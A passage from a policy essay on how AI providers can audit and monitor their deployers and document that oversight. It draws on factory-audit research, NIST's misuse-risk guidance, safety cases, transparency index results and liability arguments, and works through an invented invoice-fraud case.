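The study compares audits of the same factory under different circumstances, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the results. But nobody assigned the circumstances at random or repeated the audits to see what the auditors had missed. For example, a factory's fourth audit found about 2.8 fewer violations than its first. The factory may have become safer, or it may have learned what to hide.

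Unannounced visits made surprisingly little difference. Surprise adds little when a problem is slow to hide, such as missing toilets, because an announced visit would find it too. Nor does it help an auditor who doesn't know how to spot false payroll records. A deployer can change an AI product's settings in minutes, so advance notice probably matters much more in AI audits.

Who paid for the audit also mattered far less in the factories than the Gujarat results would suggest. One likely reason is that the Gujarat plants could choose a lenient auditor, while the same company did every factory audit and buyers nearly always decided which suppliers it visited. If so, preventing the audited company from choosing its auditor is more important than preventing it from paying for the audit, but the two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

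### Designing an audit of deployers

A deployer should therefore not choose its own auditor. Letting the provider choose would also create a conflict of interest. Unlike a clothing brand, which can replace a bad supplier, a provider that drops a bad deployer loses a paying customer. For large accounts, it would be better for an industry body or regulator to assign auditors at random from an approved list. The provider could pay a flat fee into a common fund and recover the cost through its prices.

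The auditor's fee should cover the time a proper test takes. If a children's chatbot needs three days of testing and the fee pays for three hours, the provider should expect a short report that finds few problems. The provider should also send different auditors each time, since auditors who return to the same company seem to find less.

Someone then has to check the auditor, and a second tester could do this by repeating one audit in five with the same product version and script. Checking a chatbot test is harder than checking a smoke measurement, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. The second tester should therefore repeat each conversation many times and compare the failure rate with the auditor's. If the auditor reports one failure in 1,000 conversations and the second tester finds 60 in 1,000, the auditor probably didn't do the testing.

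The deployer also needs to know beforehand what will happen after a bad result. For a faulty filter, the provider might allow two weeks for repairs and then test again at a random time within three months. For sexual content in a toy for young children, the provider should suspend access until the product passes. If the provider punishes only the worst failures, deployers with smaller ones will probably barely change, as happened with plants in Gujarat that had smaller violations.

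Cooperation and training can help as well as punishment. In a separate study of factory audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when the monitoring program signaled a cooperative approach and when the auditors were highly trained, and especially when both were true. An auditor who can explain how to fix a deployer's faulty filter may do more good than one who only reports the failure. But a provider that does nothing about a bad report has failed to act on a problem it had reason to know about.

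### Which deployers are worth auditing

Auditing every deployer would be wasteful. Suppose an inspection costs $20,000. Inspecting the more than 18,000 organizations that used Microsoft's OpenAI service in late 2023 would have cost over $360 million. Many small accounts pay less in a year than an inspector would charge for a morning. Inspecting only the 200 riskiest deployers would cost $4 million, and repeating one in five of those inspections would add $800,000. Product tests are much cheaper, since a tester can, for example, buy an AI toy and talk to it for a few days.

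Inspections can also expose secrets in a deployer's system, such as medical records or plans for a product that competes with the provider's own. An outside auditor could examine this material on the deployer's premises, use invented patient records for testing, and tell the provider only which requirements the deployer failed and why. Some secrecy is necessary to get deployers to cooperate, but the redactions in the Facebook case show its drawback. If the provider later relies on the audits to defend itself, a court will need to see more than a list of passes.

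A provider could reasonably divide its deployers as follows.

| Deployer | Suitable check | What it should establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business tool, such as the letter-writing service | Yearly self-certification, with closer checks after a complaint | Whether its business or users have changed |
| Product for children | Unannounced tests, at least yearly and after major changes | Whether safeguards survive long conversations |
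| Reseller, or a site that gives strangers direct access to the model | Inspection and test sign-ups | Whether it identifies customers and keeps banned ones out |
| Tool for hiring, credit or medical decisions | Document review, then inspection of a sample of decisions | Whether qualified people really review them |
| Customer whose prompts the provider can't read | Inspection of the customer's own monitoring | Whether anyone responds to its alerts |
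| User of a restricted hacking or biology model | Inspection before access and at intervals | Who can reach the model, and how securely |

Certification could replace some of these inspections once a suitable standard exists, if deployers can't shop around for a lenient assessor. The provider should also test a small random sample of its ordinary deployers. Some of them will have given wrong answers at sign-up, and the provider can't learn how many if it examines only the companies it already considers risky.

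## What records would prove the steps were reasonable

A provider that has vetted, monitored and audited its deployers may have to prove it, perhaps two years later and to people who suspect it of wrongdoing. Published policies won't be enough, so it needs the records its staff made at the time. Prosecutors need similar records to decide whether a compliance program is well designed, earnestly applied and effective.

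### Seven questions and their records

| Question | Record that answers it | How the record can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the provider identify its real risks? | Dated risk assessments, alongside the misuse that later occurred | Staff may have revised an assessment after the incident, or covered weapons in detail and fraud in one line |
| Did it know which deployers were riskiest? | Each deployer's risk rating, the reasons for it and every later change | Ratings may rest on what customers said at sign-up, and a list that rates almost everyone "low risk" is no help in choosing whom to check |
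| Did it have enough staff? | Reviewers' hours and skills, compared with the number of alerts | Headcount may include people with other jobs, and a short queue may mean that reviewers closed alerts unread |
| How quickly did it act? | The time from each alert to its first review, and to suspension or clearance | An average may leave out alerts that are still open |
| Did banned customers return? | Searches linking closed accounts to new ones by payment card, owner or device | Finding few matches may mean that nobody looked hard |
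| Whom did it exempt from its rules? | A register of exceptions, with the requester, approver, reason and expiry date | Staff can exempt a customer informally by ignoring its alerts |
| Did it treat large customers like small ones? | Outcomes for similar violations, grouped by the customer's revenue | Large accounts may have more innocent users, and their violations may differ in seriousness |

Response times are especially easy to present in a flattering way. Suppose a provider closes 95 of 100 alerts within a day and leaves five open for two months. If it counts only closed alerts, it can truthfully report an average response time of less than a day, even though the five open alerts may concern its most dangerous customers. A more informative record would show how many alerts remained open after one, seven and 30 days, with separate figures for the most serious ones.

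Staffing figures mean little without workload figures. If four reviewers have time for 480 alerts a week and receive 2,000, they must either leave about three-quarters unread or rush through them all. Leaving some unread can be reasonable if the reviewers read the most dangerous alerts first, but the provider then needs a record of how it ranked the alerts.

A provider can have good reasons to treat large and small customers differently. Suppose it suspends 40 of 50 small accounts within a day of confirming phishing, but only 2 of 10 large ones. A regulator should compare only the cases in which the deployer itself was at fault, and find out whether sales staff took part in the decisions.

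The regulator should also choose which cases to examine, since a provider would offer its best ones. The regulator could draw 50 alerts at random and follow each from the first warning to the final decision. Other industries already keep records that allow this. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a standard for aircraft software that requires companies to document their work so that authorities can trace it through the software's whole life.

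### Estimating what monitoring missed

Even perfect case records would leave out the violators nobody found. The provider can estimate their number with a method biologists use to count fish. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose that in three months monitoring finds 200 violators, outside reports identify 50, and 20 appear on both lists. Monitoring has found 20 of the 50 violators that outsiders identified, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all violators, the estimated total is 200 / 0.4 = 500. The two lists together contain 230 different violators, which leaves about 270 that nobody found.

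This works only if the violators on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other, but both monitoring and outsiders will tend to find careless violators. The table shows how the same totals could arise if there were 1,000 violators.

| | Careless violators | Careful violators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Found by monitoring | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Reported by outsiders | 30 | 20 | 50 |
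| On both lists | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Estimate | 200 | 800 | 500 |

Monitoring caught 40% of the violators that outsiders reported but only 20% of all violators. The rates differ because careless violators, who are easier to catch, make up 60% of the outsiders' list but only 20% of all violators. An estimate of the total number of violators based on the 40% rate is therefore only half the true number.

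If the provider can tell the two groups apart, for example by whether a violator spread the work over several accounts, it can estimate each group separately and add the results. That gives the right answer in this example, but the estimate for careful violators depends on just two matches. With three matches it would fall from 800 to 533, and with one it would rise to 1,600.

The estimate can also be too high. If monitoring mainly finds malware while outsiders mainly report false invoices, few violators will appear on both lists, even if each source is good at finding the kind of misuse it usually catches. The provider should make separate estimates for different kinds of misuse. It should also count only confirmed violators and exclude reports from people it had warned, because those reports would artificially increase the overlap.

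Planted test accounts provide a second check. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the US standards agency NIST recommends that developers periodically test their systems for detecting misuse, including by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. A provider could hire people to open 50 accounts and misuse the model realistically but harmlessly, for example by having it write invoices to companies that don't exist. The monitoring staff should not know which accounts are tests.

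If monitoring catches ten of the 50 test accounts, its detection rate is 20%, so the 200 real violators it found would suggest a total of 1,000. With so few test accounts, sampling error means the total could be anywhere from about 600 to 1,800, but even 600 is above the first estimate of 500. The tests also show where the process failed in each missed case, for example whether the system raised no alert or a reviewer dismissed one.

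Testers may not behave like criminals. A tester on a week's contract will probably be easier to catch than a fraudster who has spent a year learning to avoid the filters. NIST advises comparing a red team's skill, time and resources with those of a real attacker, and making the team's task easier to make up for any gap. For instance, a provider could tell its testers roughly what triggers an alert.

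### A fraud service and two files

Suppose the provider approved the letter-writing company in March to write letters for landlords and accountants, and the company later started a second business selling fake invoices to criminals. For $200 a month, a criminal can enter a supplier's name and receive a convincing invoice and several follow-up reminders.

On May 12 the company's traffic jumps from 200 requests a day to 6,000, and monitoring raises an alert. A reviewer reads 20 requests, sees what look like ordinary invoices and closes the alert. On May 20 a bank investigator, who has bought a subscription and learned which model the service uses, sends the provider 14 false invoices that all direct payment to the same bank account. The next day, a second reviewer finds that account number on 3,100 invoices from 700 supposed suppliers and suspends the company. In September a regulator asks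 the provider what it did.

Two providers could take exactly these steps and have very different files to show for them.

| Regulator's question | Weak file | Strong file |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you accept this company? | Its acceptance of the terms and a card payment | Its stated use, notes on its website, and a low-risk rating with reasons |
| What happened on May 12? | "Alert closed" | The 20 requests the reviewer read and the reason for closing the alert |
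| When did you learn of the fraud? | The bank's email, in a sales manager's inbox | The email, with the time it arrived and a dated note of each step that followed |
| How large was the fraud? | No answer, because the provider deleted the prompts after 30 days | The 3,100 invoices, which the reviewer saved before suspending the account |
| Did the company come back? | No record of a search | A search by payment card, owner and bank account number, which found two more accounts |
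| What did you change? | A new sentence in the usage policy | A check that groups invoices by payment account, and the results of running it on other customers' recent traffic |

The strong file shows that a reviewer had the company's invoices open on May 12 and let them pass, which a victim's lawyer would certainly use against the provider. But the provider can also use the file to show that those 20 invoices looked unremarkable. With the weak file, the regulator could suppose that nobody read anything. If the 20 invoices had all named the same bank account, the strong file would have been evidence of carelessness, so good records help a provider only if its conduct was reasonable.

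The provider also can't conceal when the complaint arrived, because the bank has a copy. If the regulator is the FTC and it applies its standard from the Rytr case, May 20 is probably the day the provider had reason to know what this customer was doing. The strong file would show that the provider investigated and suspended the account within a day. With the weak file, the provider may be unable to prove that anyone read the complaint before the suspension, or that the complaint led to it.

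### What NIST's draft and safety cases add

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is voluntary and apparently still a draft, which was open for comments until March 15 of that year. It covers deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or sexual images of children. Invoice fraud is mostly outside its scope, but many of the same records would be useful.

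NIST's draft sets seven objectives, from identifying risks before training to disclosing how the company manages them. For each recommended practice, NIST lists documents that could show whether and how a company carried it out. A company that prefers a different practice can document that instead and explain why it thinks the alternative works at least as well.

Some of these lists include more than companies usually write down. For its risk assessment, a developer would describe who might misuse the model, how they would do it and what harm could follow. It would also explain why it thinks its list of threats is complete enough and, where possible, compare its past predictions with what happened. That comparison would reveal, for example, if a provider had rated invoice fraud "unlikely" for three years while closing hundreds of accounts for it.

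For a red-team exercise, NIST asks for the team's goal, expertise, time, resources and level of access, as well as the results, so a reader could judge how thorough the exercise was. For each decision to deploy a model, the developer should record why it judged the risk of misuse to be adequately managed. For monitoring, it should summarize what it does on each distribution channel and how it finds out whether that works. A provider that sells through its own API and two cloud companies would therefore need three summaries, and writing them might reveal that its monitoring of one channel is inadequate.

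NIST mostly asks for summaries, though. A developer can satisfy the item on incident response by describing its process and who is responsible for what, without producing any incident records. None of the lists includes the time from alert to action, exceptions granted to customers, or a comparison of large and small accounts. A provider could follow the draft and still have only weak evidence to show a regulator.

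A court might still take the draft seriously. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can already influence American negligence cases, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have done. Common practice doesn't settle that question. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not equipping it with a working radio receiver. Many tugboats had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a provider can't excuse poor records by showing that its competitors' records are equally poor.

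A safety case connects documents like these in a single argument. The idea comes from nuclear energy and other hazardous industries, and researchers are adapting it to AI. The company states a claim about safety, divides it into smaller, testable claims, and gives evidence for each. For safeguards against misuse, the main claim might be that a person of ordinary technical skill is unlikely to be able to use the model to run a large invoice fraud for more than a week. The table shows one way to support that claim.

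| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring raises an alert within three days | Planted test accounts | Testers who are easier to catch than real fraudsters |
| Reviewers recognize the fraud | Reviewers' decisions on planted cases | Cases that look suspicious one request at a time |
| Staff suspend the account within two days of the alert | The log of alerts and suspensions | Serious alerts that are still open |
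| The customer can't easily return | Test applications from previously banned testers | Accounts bought from resellers |

This makes hidden assumptions easier to find. In the invented case, the provider had assumed that a reviewer could recognize fraud by reading a few requests. If it had written that down as a claim needing evidence, somebody might have tested it before May. The company should also decide in advance what it will do if the evidence is unfavorable. NIST similarly asks developers to record the steps they will take if measurements suggest that their safeguards are inadequate.

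The provider writes its own safety case, so it can choose a claim that is easy to prove or present weak tests in an impressive structure. NIST warns that safeguards are often brittle and that methods for judging them are still immature. A court should therefore read the test results before giving much weight to the argument built on them.

### What providers disclose

Outsiders can see very little of this evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers made some of the questions harder, kept only nine unchanged, and scored a partly different set of companies.

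According to Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the center contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Its researchers compiled reports for six companies that did not.

The results most relevant to restraining deployers were as follows.

| What companies disclosed | Number of companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Which uses they permit and prohibit | 13 |
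| All five items about usage policies, including how they enforce them and how often | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Tests of how well their safeguards work | 3 (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) |
| Enough detail for outsiders to repeat those tests | 0 |
| Detailed statistics on how much people use their main model | 0 |

Every company published its rules, but few published evidence that the rules or safeguards had any effect. OpenAI also disclosed less about enforcement over time. In 2024 it cited a document that described automated classifiers, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions, bans and investigations of unusual API traffic. The corresponding 2025 document, for its o3 model, described little more than the model's ability to refuse to use its image generator if a prompt might violate OpenAI's policies.

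OpenAI had not stopped enforcing its policies, as its suspension of FoloToy later that year shows. The Index measures what companies disclose, not how well they behave, so a company can score highly while admitting a weakness. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second with 72. Both said they lacked information from deployers about how much people used their models and for what. Their honesty is commendable, but a company that doesn't know what its deployers are doing will struggle to prove that it restrained them.

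### Records for show, hindsight and privilege

A company can produce all these records and still restrain nobody. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Companies kept up their formal compliance procedures while serious safety problems persisted.

To guard against a compliance program kept for show, a regulator can look for records that such a program would be unlikely to produce. These include records of customers the provider turned away, revenue it gave up, salespeople whom the compliance staff overruled, and tests the safeguards failed. If a provider has 10,000 deployers and its file contains no failures or disagreements, someone has probably removed them. A determined company could stage a few such incidents, so the regulator should also rely on tests by people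 the provider did not choose.

Hindsight is a separate problem, because once everyone knows that the letter-writing company was selling fraud, the May 12 alert looks like an obvious warning and closing it looks foolish. The provider's best reply is to show what else the reviewer saw at the time. If 40 accounts triggered the same alert that week and 39 were honest businesses that had grown quickly, closing the alert after reading 20 requests looks much more reasonable.

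The provider should also record why it rejected a precaution, including what it would have cost. Suppose that in January it decided against a $500,000 system for grouping invoices by payment account because it had seen only three invoice frauds in a year. A note of that decision may look callous to a jury in December, but without it the jury may conclude that nobody considered the problem. Hindsight can also favor the provider, because after two years without a known incident, a poor monitoring system can seem adequate when the provider was merely lucky or never found out what it had missed.

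Lawyers may advise the provider to keep its investigations confidential under legal privilege, which generally lets a client withhold communications with its lawyers about legal advice. In American law, the privilege doesn't generally cover the underlying facts, so sending a copy of an alert log to the legal department doesn't make the log privileged. If a provider uses an internal investigation to prove that it was careful, it will usually have to show the investigation to the other side.

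Providers should keep factual records separate from legal advice. Reviewers can log alerts, decisions and test results in the ordinary way, while lawyers give their advice about liability in separate documents. Some reviewers will write less candidly if they expect an opposing lawyer to read their notes. But a provider that claims privilege over everything may keep its records confidential and then have no evidence to use in its own defense.

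### Whether liability discourages investigation

Ramakrishnan raises the more serious objection that the threat of a lawsuit may discourage companies from investigating at all. A company already has commercial reasons to avoid discovering that its product is dangerous. If it does investigate, it can cite its diligence in court, but the records of its investigation may also help a victim prove causation. They may even show that the company knew about the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because American regulators can require car and chemical companies to run tests and submit safety reports.

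In the first lawsuits over chatbots, both sides use the company's testing history. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, and pointed to a published scorecard showing that the model had passed. If safety staff did object in writing, those messages would help the family's case, so a company worried about future lawsuits might discourage its staff from putting objections in writing.

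Planted test accounts create the same difficulty. If a provider finds that it misses 80% of them, that figure is perhaps the most damaging one in its records, while a competitor that has never run the test can say it knew of no serious weakness.

The incentive can affect how a company releases a model. The provider's logs may help a victim prove that an attacker used the model through an API, but there may be no such evidence if the attacker downloaded the weights. The victim's need to prove causation therefore favors releasing the weights, which is riskier. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law partly offsets this, because a court could find the decision to release the weights careless. He does not think strict liability would solve the problem, because it would remove that offset and make evidence of causation even more costly to the company.

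Kierans and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that thorough documentation reduces a responsible company's liability. They rely partly on nuclear security research in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good governance records can significantly reduce a company's exposure and make insurance and finance easier to get. This is useful evidence of how professionals expect to treat such records. However, it comes from a heavily regulated industry, and it doesn't compare the court outcomes of companies that investigated with those of companies that did not.

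Remaining ignorant of violations also protects a company less than it seems to, because victims, banks and former employees have their own records, and a company can have reason to know about a violation it chose not to investigate. Ramakrishnan himself points out that negligence law lets a company's general counsel tell its leaders that following or exceeding best practice offers some protection against ruinous damages.

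How the provider responds to bad test results probably matters most. If its first test shows that its system misses 80% of planted accounts, and six months later the repaired system misses 45%, the two results together are good evidence of care. If it files the first result and does nothing, it would have been legally safer not to run the test. Liability therefore encourages a provider to investigate problems it is willing to fix, but discourages it from investigating those it expects to be too expensive to fix.

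Wan and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this fear. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four disclosed risk evaluations when they released the model. The researchers suggest that reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely, whereas reporting capabilities helps sell the product. Reporting risks can also bring bad publicity, so the figures can't show how much of the gap comes from fear of lawsuits.

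Legislatures could penalize developers for failing to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that cause harm after failing to take reasonable measures to discover and disclose it, or after failing to hire credible independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for not hiring those investigators. He doubts these penalties would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate in advance and let officials or independent experts check their work.

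A regulator could require every large provider to accept planted test accounts that imitate misuse by deployers, and to report how many it caught. No provider would then be at a disadvantage for measuring its own failures, and courts could compare providers' detection rates. A legislature could also keep the results out of private lawsuits, which would make providers more willing to cooperate, but victims would lose some of the best evidence that a provider knew its monitoring was poor.
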